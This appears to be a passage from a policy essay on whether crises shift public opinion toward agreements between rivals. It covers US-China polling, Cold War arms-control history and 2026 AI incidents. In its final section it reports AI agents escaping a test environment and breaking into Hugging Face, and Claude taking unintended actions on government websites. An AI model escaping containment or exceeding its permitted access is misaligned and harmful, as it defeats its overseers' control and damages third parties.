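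Polls by other organisations found the same movement. In May 2026, a few days after Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, YouGov asked Americans whether the United States should seek a closer or a more distant relationship with China. Thirty-five per cent said closer. Fifteen per cent said more distant, down from 33% three years earlier. NPR, Ipsos and the Chicago Council released a poll the same month, though they had asked its China questions in March. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that the share calling China an adversary fell from 29% in 2021 to 21%, while the share calling it a rival rose from 31% to 37%. Support for a large cut in trade, even at a cost to consumers, fell from 57% to 34%. Montanaro (2026), in *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*, reports that 62% opposed such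 a cut.

Americans' feelings about China were still mostly cold in September 2026, according to Clancy's *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Israel loses ground as US opposition to arms shipments surges* (2026) reports a Reagan Institute survey from that November in which 36% of Americans named China as their country's greatest threat, more than named any other country.

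The Chicago Council attributes the warming mostly to American politics. It says Democrats who had accepted competition with China under Joe Biden disliked Trump's version, tariffs raised prices, and threats at home came to seem more pressing than threats abroad. In its surveys, Democratic support for engagement rose 19 points in one year, while Republican support rose five, from 28% to 33%.

Pew's figures fit this explanation only in part. Between 2025 and 2026 the share with a favourable view of China rose 8 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, as the explanation predicts. But between 2024 and 2025 it rose 7 points among Republicans, from 9% to 16%, and only 5 among Democrats. Pew did its 2025 interviews in March, before the "Liberation Day" tariffs of April, so a reaction to those tariffs can't have started the rise. Republicans may have felt less threatened by China once their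 own party held the White House.

Views of China have also recovered from their pandemic lows in other countries. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 37 countries in the first half of that year and found opinion of China improving, with record highs in some places. American party politics can't explain this improvement. It is consistent with memories of the pandemic fading everywhere, though poorer countries are much warmer towards China than rich ones, and people in some of them may simply like its trade and investment.

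Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a less interventionist American foreign policy, attributes the warming towards China to deeper changes, above all young people's disillusionment with the American dream and weariness with US dominance. Young people's views have moved the most. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China* shows support for engagement rising from 38% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 among the youngest adults, and from 38% to 48% among baby boomers. But a slow loss of faith in the American dream doesn't easily explain a 21-point rise in one year, or why the youngest adults were no more supportive of engagement than baby boomers in 2024. The Business Times' *Are Americans really warming to China?* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that people grew tired of the harm confrontation does them. That fits the collapse in support for cutting trade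 and may be the best single explanation, though the polls can't rule out the others.

The warming began before the AI incidents of 2026, whatever caused it. Favourability had risen in three consecutive years by March 2026, and the "enemy" share had already dropped by January. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, also found fewer voters calling China an enemy in 2025 than in 2023. At the recent pace of six points a year, three points of warming in the six months around an incident would only continue the existing trend, so an opinion shock would have to show up as a change in that trend.

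### Fear of falling behind

A rival can frighten people without harming anyone. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and the rocket that carried it could also carry a warhead to the United States. President Eisenhower's approval fell from over 70% in early 1957 to about 50% by the spring of 1958. A recession and the fight over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, also contributed to the fall. Even so, the drop shows that an event can meet every condition for a rally in public support for the president without producing one.

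The United States then adopted policies to race the Soviet Union. In 1958 the Defense Department set up the research agency now called DARPA, Congress created NASA, and the National Defense Education Act put about a billion dollars into science, mathematics and languages. Politicians including John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it had already greatly expanded its missile programme.

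The two governments kept cooperating during the race. In January 1958, less than four months after the launch, they signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. Later that year they began talks on banning nuclear tests, and both stopped testing while the talks went on. Fear of falling behind didn't prevent these steps, but it did keep them from slowing the missile programmes.

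The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within days people were calling it a "Sputnik moment". R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, and DeepSeek said it had trained its models for a small fraction of the usual cost. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Trump called the release a "wake-up call".

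Some policies that people connect with DeepSeek came too early to have been caused by it. Trump announced Stargate, a plan for up to $500 billion of AI data centres, on 21 January, and signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI on 23 January, both before the market panic. The measures that followed the panic were mostly aimed at China. Texas, the US Navy and several foreign governments barred DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in July it published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. But it reversed the H20 decision that summer and later allowed sales of the stronger H200, so its policy did not harden steadily.

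Americans' opinion of China improved instead. Pew interviewed Americans about two months after DeepSeek's release and found that the share with a favourable view of China had risen from 16% to 21% since the previous year, while the share calling it an enemy had fallen from 42% to 33%. Annual polls can't rule out a brief dip in February, but if fear of China's AI made Americans dislike China, the effect was too small or too short to show up in March. The alarm seems to have been mostly among investors and officials.

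The fear does show in opinion on technology policy. In YouGov's poll of May 2026, 53% of Americans opposed American companies sharing AI research with Chinese ones and 10% supported it. For medical research, 31% were opposed and 39% in favor. In the poll that NPR and Ipsos ran with the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 69% wanted to ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China, almost the same share as in 2025. People can therefore want better relations with China and still oppose sharing AI research with it. For an AI agreement, that opposition matters more than the wish for better relations, and the warming toward China since 2023 has done little to change it. An incident channel might avoid this opposition because it would share warnings and not research, but these polls included no question about one.

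### Shared danger or a rival's act

El Baz and Bach (2026) report in *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* that half of Americans already call AI a critical threat. After an incident, Americans could direct that fear at the technology or at China. COVID-19 endangered everyone, but most Americans came to see it as something China had done. The Flight 007 disaster began with a navigation error that any airline could have made, but the American and Soviet governments each described it as the other's crime.

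People's prior beliefs will push them towards one interpretation of an incident. Seventy-eight per cent of Americans think China wants to dominate the world, according to the Chicago Council's poll of March 2026, so an unexplained failure with some Chinese connection would look suspicious from the start. The wording of poll questions matters as well. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* reports that supporters of both parties in a Brookings Institution survey disliked the Chinese government but viewed the Chinese people favourably. Asking whether "China" caused an incident may therefore get a different answer from asking whether a company in Hangzhou did.

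National averages can conceal the two readings. Let $b$ be the share of people who blame the rival, $l$ the fall in support for an agreement among them, and $g$ the rise in support among everyone else. The change in overall support is

$$\Delta = (1-b)\,g - b\,l$$

which is positive only if $b < g/(g+l)$. With an invented fall of 10 points among those who blame the rival and a rise of 8 among the rest, support grows as long as fewer than 44% blame the rival. At 30% it rises by 2.6 points. At 78%, the share that blamed China for COVID-19, it falls by 6. A poll that found no overall change might be hiding a large gain and a large loss that cancelled out.

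To find $l$ and $g$, a researcher would need a panel survey about a specific agreement that also asked, after the incident, whom people held responsible. Even then, those who blamed China would mostly be people like Dana, who already viewed it unfavourably and might have turned against an agreement for other reasons. A survey experiment that varied only who built the system would avoid this problem. Running it in both countries would be better still, since Chinese citizens who read an American failure as an American attack could be just as much of an obstacle to an agreement.

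Some signs of whether people blame the rival or see the danger as shared would appear before any poll. If leaders name a country on the first evening, most of their supporters will probably follow. If the two governments let the same investigators see the system's records, people in both countries may come to see the danger as shared. If the records stay sealed, each public will be left with its own government's version, as in 1983. The first measures politicians propose would also be a sign. After DeepSeek, they proposed bans on a Chinese product and limits on chips for China. A call for rules that also bind American laboratories would be good evidence that people saw the danger as shared.

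## Whether public opinion causes agreements between rivals or follows them

If Dana came to support a treaty with China after the blackout, and the two governments signed one a year later, a poll on the day of the signing couldn't show whether voters like her had pushed the president or the president had persuaded them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good case for studying which came first, because Gallup polled Americans before, during and after it. The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than at any other time, and they signed two agreements within ten months.

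### From the missile crisis to the test ban

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop any more from arriving. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Option Space counts both agreements as responses to the crisis, and as groundwork for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the SALT I arms agreement of 1972.

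The campaign for a test ban began years before the crisis. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and fallout became a political issue. When Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed an end to atmospheric tests in 1956, Vice President Richard Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense", according to Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013). Stevenson lost, but by 1957 about six in ten Americans told Gallup they would support a halt if other countries joined. Scientists in St Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of women demonstrated against testing. Boyer calls the mood of those years "a full-blown fallout scare" in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984).

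Governments had also been negotiating since 1958. Declassified documents collected by the National Security Archive show that American negotiators worried about world public opinion, as well as pressure from allies, Soviet weapons and the spread of nuclear arms to other countries. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, Washington and London offered a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, which Moscow rejected. So the American majority, the organised movement and most of the eventual terms were in place before the missiles were discovered in Cuba, but the Soviet Union had not yet agreed.

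Americans were less afraid after the Cuban Missile Crisis than before it, according to polls gathered in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003). In September 1961, 53% expected a world war within five years, but in April 1963 only 24% did. No national poll covered the worst week of the crisis, but researchers interviewed 547 people in two Illinois towns between 27 October and 4 November 1962. Of these, 45% thought the Cuban affair had made war with Russia less likely, and 28% thought it had made war more likely. Many Americans also believed they had won. In December, 45% expected Soviet power to decline over the coming year, the only time between 1960 and 1980 that this was the more common answer.

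| Gallup polls of Americans | Jan 1962 | Dec 1962 | June 1963 | Aug 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A peaceful settlement with Russia is possible | 53% | 61% | 48% | 44% |
| It is impossible | 35% | 32% | 37% | 39% |
| Approve of Kennedy as president | 79% | 76% | 61% | 62% |

Kennedy's approval had been 61% just before the crisis, so the rally effect was about 15 points, and it had gone by June. Hope of a settlement with Russia also rose after the crisis, though the December question asked about "Russia and the West", which may have raised the figure. It then fell by 17 points in eight months. The June poll began the day after the hotline agreement, and the August poll began ten days after the treaty was signed. If a warmer public had been pushing the two governments towards agreement, hope should have risen as the agreements approached.

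In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground tests. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the talks stalled. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American group against testing, carried messages between the two men and in the spring urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech. Kennedy gave it on 10 June at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their own attitude to the Soviet Union, announced new talks in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Few Americans reacted. In the following week the White House received under a thousand letters about the speech and some 28,000 about a freight-rate bill. Soviet newspapers printed the text in full.

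The hotline agreement followed ten days later. It needed no Senate vote, and public opinion seems to have had almost no influence on it. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages had taken close to twelve hours to be decoded and reach Kennedy, and officials on both sides wanted something faster.

*Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported on 8 July, a week before the Moscow test-ban talks, that 47% favoured a ban without conditions, 26% favoured it with conditions and 17% were against. Most of the doubts were about cheating. Eleven per cent would accept a ban if Russia kept its word, another 11% only with inspection, and 15% opposed it because they expected Russia to break it. In the same survey, 82% approved of Kennedy's 1961 decision to resume testing after the Soviets had done so. People who wanted a ban also wanted to stay ahead,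 and the two aims are compatible if the ban binds both sides. The Democratic National Committee reprinted the article, so the party evidently thought it useful.

The negotiators then removed the main doubt by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Tests anywhere else can be detected from outside the country that carries them out, so neither side had to take the other's word or admit inspectors. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the final talks took 12 days. An agreement to limit AI systems has no similarly easy solution at present, because a training run doesn't release radioactive debris that other countries can detect.

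Majority support in polls did not guarantee that the Senate would approve the test ban treaty. By Cousins's account, Kennedy told a group of campaigners on 7 August that letters to Congress were running about 15 to 1 against the treaty and that it would fall short of two-thirds if senators voted that day. A new Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, advised by Kennedy on whom to approach, bought advertisements and enlisted churches, unions, scientists and business leaders. By September, about 80% of Americans polled by Harris approved of the treaty. A majority had favoured a ban all along, and the campaign's harder job was to get them to write letters. Background checks for gun buyers have had the same problem in Congress, but an organised campaign with the president's support solved it for the treaty in seven weeks.

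Kennedy also had to satisfy people who knew about weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests. Time reported that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 16 votes to 1, but that several senators reserved the right to change their minds. Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, who had been doubtful, came out in favour in September. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

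The public supported a nuclear test ban years before any government signed one, but in 1963 the leaders moved first on the treaty itself and then sought public support to get it ratified. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have mainly influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had seen how easily they could lose control of events. An essay in The New York Review of Books reached much the same view. It doubted that "the force of public opinion alone" would have been enough and credited the shock of the crisis together with Khrushchev's need to cut the cost of the arms race. The case is a little like that of Greece and Turkey in 1999, when the foreign ministers were already talking before the earthquakes.

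The treaty also had some influence on public opinion. The fallout scare ended once the tests moved underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing for decades. Boyer's "From Activism to Apathy" describes the decline in public activism against nuclear weapons that followed.

### The freeze movement and "The Day After"

Twenty years later the American public pressed much harder for an arms agreement, but at first did not get one. The nuclear freeze movement wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, reports that by 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze, and that as many doubted the Soviet Union would honour one. Hundreds of thousands marched in New York that June. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983,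 but the Senate rejected one in October. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Evidently many people who supported a freeze voted on other issues.

On 20 November 1983, ABC showed "The Day After", a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to between 80 and 100 million people. The broadcast was the closest thing in this period to a controlled test of public fear. Freeze groups organised viewing parties hoping to win converts, and conservatives predicted hysteria, but the telephone hotlines for distraught viewers received few calls.

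Two groups of researchers had planned surveys in advance. One group ran national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film, and reported them in *Before and after The Day After* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986). Views on defence and nuclear war did not shift. Only one change surprised the researchers, a rally effect in Reagan's favour. George Shultz, the secretary of state, had said on ABC straight after the film that the whole purpose of American policy was to prevent such a war, and some viewers may have believed him.

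Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked different questions and got a different answer. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast, and more of them intended to do something about it, especially those who had watched. But they also felt less able to make a difference, and thought survival less likely and less desirable. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it, which is plausible, but the news could also explain it. Within three days of the broadcast, the West German parliament had approved new American missiles and Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

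The two studies are compatible if the film changed how much people cared about nuclear war but not which policy they preferred, perhaps because most had already heard the arguments. The film's timing may also have weakened its effect. Expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were falling before the film was shown, according to a University of Chicago thesis by Powell.

The film's most important viewer was Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed". Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his policy, and says that Reagan went ahead with the new missiles in Europe and ordered faster work on missile defence. In January 1984 Reagan gave a noticeably softer speech about the Soviet Union, but by then he had other reasons to do so, including reports that Moscow had mistaken a NATO exercise in November 1983 for preparations for an attack.

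Agreement came only after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He met Reagan at Geneva in November 1985, and in December 1987 the two signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. Every year Gallup asked Americans whether they expected the next year to be peaceful or troubled. The share expecting a peaceful year was 11% at the end of 1983, 13% in the week before the Geneva summit and 20% in the week before the INF signing. It reached 30% a year later and 37% at the end of 1989. Most of the rise came after the treaty, though the question was about the whole world and not only the Soviet Union. By May 1990, 84% thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible, compared with 57% in late 1964.

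The freeze movement can still claim some credit. Reagan first proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981, partly to answer protests in Europe, and expected Moscow to refuse. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted roughly that offer. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was ready when politics changed because public pressure had helped produce a proposal, though nobody in the movement had planned this.

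### Elite cues and who gives them

Most people know very little about any particular agreement. In December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, a Pew Research Center poll found that a majority favoured it and that 83% had heard little or nothing about it. People who know this little have to rely on other people's judgement. They might support a treaty because a senator they trust supports it, or oppose it because a president they dislike supports it.

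*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (John Zaller, 1992) argues that when leaders of both parties take the same position, the people who follow politics most closely are the quickest to adopt it. When the parties disagree, these people move furthest apart, because they know what their side thinks. A rise in support after a president endorses a deal may therefore be an effect of the endorsement, in which case it isn't evidence of what produced the deal.

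Who sends the cue also matters. In 2017 the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks ran a survey experiment on 1,200 Americans, described for general readers in Mattes and Weeks (2018). Respondents read about a fictional president in 2027, when tension with China over the Arctic was high. The researchers randomly varied whether the president was known as a hawk, who prefers military pressure, or a dove, who prefers diplomacy. They also randomly varied whether the president then withdrew troops and cancelled exercises or left things as they were.

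Making the gesture raised disapproval of a dove by 35 points and disapproval of a hawk by 12. The difference is 23 points, and with about 300 people in each of the four groups, chance alone would seldom produce one of more than about 11. Respondents then learned how China had responded. If it took advantage, both presidents lost approval, the dove more. If it responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. The journal article, "Hawks, Doves, and Peace" (Mattes and Weeks 2019), gives two reasons for the hawk's advantage. Voters are more confident that peace is wise when a hawk proposes it, and they come to see the hawk as a moderate.

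The president in the experiment's scenario made a concession without getting a written commitment in return, so the experiment probably overstates the political damage from agreeing to an incident channel, where both sides make the same concession. Still, it suggests that a president with Trump's record of confronting China could make a deal in 2026 with less political damage than a Democrat could.

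Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain what a dove can do about this. Their evidence is a mathematical model and a comparison of four treaties, and it concerns senators more than voters. In the model, politician $i$ judges military spending by

$$U_i(m_D) = (1 - m_D) + \gamma_i\,\frac{m_D}{m_D + m_F}$$

Here $m_D$ is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and $m_F$ is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's portion of whatever the two are competing for, multiplied by $\gamma_i$, which is higher for hawks. The level of spending that suits politician $i$ best works out as

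$$m_D^{*} = \sqrt{\gamma_i\, m_F} - m_F$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country and its rival each have a share of 0.25. A hawk with $\gamma = 1$ is content with the country's share, while a dove with $\gamma = 0.64$ would prefer 0.15 whether or not the rival cuts anything. A senator who sees the hawk sign a treaty can infer that the rival is likely to comply, because otherwise the hawk wouldn't have signed. The senator can infer less from a dove's signature, because a dove might have signed even if the rival was unlikely to comply.

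A dove can get round this by winning over a senator who is both expert and hawkish, whose support reassures the others. That senator can demand concessions in return, usually military spending that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. George W. Bush made few concessions to get the Moscow Treaty of 2002 through the Senate, where no one voted against it. Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons before the Senate approved New START, a similar treaty, by 71 votes to 26. Jimmy Carter was close to such a bargain over the SALT II treaty in 1979 when a series of crises, ending in the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, made senators think worse of Moscow. The concessions needed to pass the treaty became more than he could offer, and he withdrew it.

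Crises prevented the ratification of SALT II by changing minds about the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs' demand for more underground tests in 1963 also looks like a premium, meaning a concession made to win ratification, although Kreps and colleagues don't examine that treaty in detail. A Democratic president who wanted a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems might have to accept more spending on military AI outside its terms, and the net effect on safety could be small.

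In both studies, public opinion plays a limited role. Voters and senators determine how politically difficult an agreement is, and the difficulty depends on which leader proposes it. Neither study shows voters demanding an agreement.

### When one rival has no elections

This research is mostly about American voters, and Xi Jinping doesn't face voters like them. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage disappears where the public can't remove its leader. A hawk's reputation is useful because it reassures people who know less than the leader does. The officials who can threaten an autocrat usually know as much as he does, so they don't need that reassurance. An agreement then depends on whether the leader wants one, and doves want one more than hawks do.

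Goldfien tests this on two cases, Reagan with Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. In both, an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove. Gorbachev and Sadat valued a partner who could win his own public's support, while Reagan and Begin valued one who plainly wanted a deal. The argument is persuasive on these cases, but both ended in agreement, and testing a theory about which pairs succeed also requires pairs that failed. The argument also implies that a crisis does less to produce agreement through public opinion than advocates of that view suppose. An AI incident could improve the chances of agreement by changing what Xi wants, and only indirectly by changing what Chinese citizens want.

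Chinese opinion can still matter, because people can protest even if they can't vote. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Powerful Patriots* (2014), compares two crises with the United States. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the government let crowds besiege the US embassy in Beijing. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001, it kept protesters off the streets. Weiss argues that permitting protests signals resolve to the other side, because they are risky to stop and make it harder to give way, while preventing them signals a wish to settle. If she is right, visible public anger in China after an AI incident would partly reflect what the government had already decided.

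Beijing can also make compromise more acceptable to the Chinese public. In a survey experiment reported in *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a leader who retreats in a territorial dispute. Respondents accepted the retreat more readily when the leader appealed to China's peaceful character, and less readily when the United States had made a military threat. A Chinese leader with a good justification for an AI agreement probably has room to sign it, but an American president who tried to force one with threats might make signing harder.

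The asymmetry also affects timing. Chinese censors can limit how much people learn about an incident in the first few days, so Beijing has some control over whether it causes a sudden shift in Chinese public opinion. Washington has much less control over whether an incident does so in the United States.

### Evidence that would separate cause from effect

The 1963 case lacks a repeated poll on the test ban itself from the autumn of 1962 onwards. Harris's July survey came four weeks after Kennedy's speech, so it can't show whether the speech or the Cuban missile crisis had raised support. For an AI agreement, pollsters would need one poll from before the incident, another in the days before any leader endorses the proposal, and a third after the endorsement. A rise in support before the endorsement would be the public's own reaction, while a rise only afterwards would suggest that people were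 taking their cue from leaders.

Even the order of events doesn't prove causation, because leaders anticipate public opinion. A president may open talks because he expects the public to welcome them, and the polls will then seem to follow him. An archival record of a leader reading a poll and changing course would be strong evidence that opinion mattered. Kennedy's worry about the letters to Congress comes close, but it affected how he promoted a treaty he had already negotiated.

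Another test is to compare agreements that need legislative approval with agreements that don't. If opinion causes agreements, it should affect treaties more than arrangements like the hotline, which officials can settle by themselves. The comparison is hard to interpret because governments choose the form of an agreement, and a president who expects to lose in the Senate will look for a form that avoids a vote.

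A survey experiment could measure the cue directly. Half the respondents would read about a serious AI incident. Within each half, a randomly chosen group would also be told that the president supported an incident channel with China. The results would show the separate effects of the incident and the endorsement, and whether the incident makes people more likely to follow the endorsement. With 1,200 people, as in the experiment on hawks and doves, the survey could detect that last effect only if it were larger than about 11 points. Detecting an effect of five points would take about 6,100 people, and a version in China, with Xi's endorsement in place of the president's, would need another 6,100.

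## What AI incidents have done to public opinion

Pollsters asked Americans about a nuclear test ban too seldom to show whether the Cuban missile crisis had changed their minds. They ask about AI much more often, so the incidents of 2026 are a better test of whether such events change public opinion. So far it seems that the main incident alarmed people who learned of it, but most people didn't learn of it, and national opinion hardly moved.

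### The incidents of July, October and November

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were pursuing the goal of the test, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Hugging Face had announced the intrusion a week earlier without knowing whose system was responsible. OpenAI (2026) brought in outside security advisers. In late August it published a technical report that called the incident a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

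The label is fair because the incident fell well short of a catastrophe and made a larger danger credible, at least to people who follow AI. But nobody lost electricity or had money taken from a bank account, and OpenAI said the agents hadn't affected its customers' data or its products. The main victim was a company that few people outside the industry have heard of.

In October a second company, Anthropic, reported milder incidents. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Anthropic's model, Claude, did things it shouldn't have on real websites, including sites run by federal, state and local government agencies. The company judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. It withheld the affected organisations' names, partly at their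 request. That was reasonable, but it meant journalists had no named victim to interview.

The November outages were the opposite case. On 12 November a single faulty router in Arkansas brought down American air traffic communications, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. Within days, separate faults hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication of a link between the outages or of an attack. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, also thought the outages were probably unconnected. Conspiracy theories spread anyway. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) describes people in the United States and Britain panic buying generators.

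AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages, which is very different from an AI system shutting down air traffic. Companies are hurrying to patch flaws that AI tools have found, and a hurried patch can break things.

Millions of people noticed the outages, which AI didn't cause, but an event that AI did cause attracted much less notice. One of the eight criteria for an effective warning shot is that people see AI as the cause, whether or not it was. The outages might have met this criterion if people had settled on AI as the explanation, but many of the theories were about a cyber-attack, and a public that suspects foreign hackers is probably less willing to make a deal with a foreign government.

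### Polls before and after the disclosure

The cleanest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked people twice whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The results are in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. YouGov, an online pollster, asked about trust in AI in early April and again from 25 to 27 July, days after the disclosure.

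| Question | Before | After | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | −2 | about ±4.7 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more good than harm | 34% (March) | 34% (September) | 0 | about ±4.7 |
| YouGov: do not trust AI to make ethical decisions | 64% (April) | 73% (July) | +9 | about ±5 |
| YouGov: trust AI to make ethical decisions | 23% (April) | 11% (July) | −12 | about ±5 |

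The margin on a change is larger than the margin on either poll, because both polls contain error:

$$m_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September margin was similar, a change between the two polls would have to be at least about 4.7 points to be statistically significant, so the two-point fall could be sampling error.

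The YouGov change is well outside the margin of error and came within a week of the disclosure, but it may not reflect an opinion shock, because the answer options seem to have differed. In April, YouGov (2026) offered a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 18% chose "a fair amount". In July, YouGov (2026) reported only the shares who did and did not trust AI. Someone who trusts AI a fair amount may well say no when asked for a plain yes or no, so that 18% could account for the whole fall in trust without anybody having changed their mind. Repeating the April wording would settle this cheaply.

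The available polling figures on the speed of AI development come from after the disclosure, so they can't show whether opinion jumped in July. In YouGov's July poll, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Later in the year, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% thought its development "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. If the two questions are close enough to compare, opinion held steady after July.

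Support for AI regulation was already high before the incident was disclosed, which left little room for a crisis to raise it. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found in June, a month before the disclosure, that 89% of Americans wanted independent review of powerful systems before release and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one. Quinnipiac's September finding that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, is therefore weak evidence of a reaction to the incident.

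Wording alone can also move poll results further than most events do. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June survey that asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, so two polls taken on the same day could differ by 19 points. Quinnipiac found in March that 80% were concerned about AI, and in September that 73% were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. The questions differ, so the seven-point gap is not evidence of a trend.

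Public opinion changed more before the incidents than during them. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their lives. By March 2026 it was 55%, a rise of about a point a month with no incident on the scale of Hugging Face. At that rate the figure would have reached about 61% by September, but it stopped rising in the months when the incidents happened. The incidents evidently didn't make opinion worsen faster, though it would be wrong to conclude that they reassured people.

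The Quinnipiac question is also a poor measure of the opinions the incidents would be likely to change. A nurse who finds AI useful for her paperwork could read about the Hugging Face incident, become frightened of runaway AI agents, and still answer that AI does more good than harm in her day. The question about human survival is a much better measure, but Quinnipiac's March release has no earlier figure for it. Even in September, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and only 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves, the danger the Hugging Face incident illustrated.

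### What happened when people heard about Hugging Face

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, happened to be running focus groups on AI when the news came out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one on 28 and 29 July and the other on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages persuade them.

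The first script cited warnings about catastrophic risks from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with a plain account of what had happened at Hugging Face. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants stopped treating warnings about the larger dangers as scaremongering, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident, though OpenAI had disclosed it three or four weeks earlier.

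This suggests an effect, but the design is weak. The summary doesn't report scores or the number of participants. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, such as by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, and those changes may have helped. The firm was also looking for a narrative that would build support for safety rules. Focus groups can find an argument that works, but a few dozen people who agreed to spend an evening discussing politics can't show how well it would work on the country as a whole.

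The small national change and the strong effect in the groups are compatible. Let $h$ be the share of people who heard about the incident and $s$ the number of points by which it moved them. The national change is then

$$\Delta = h\,s$$

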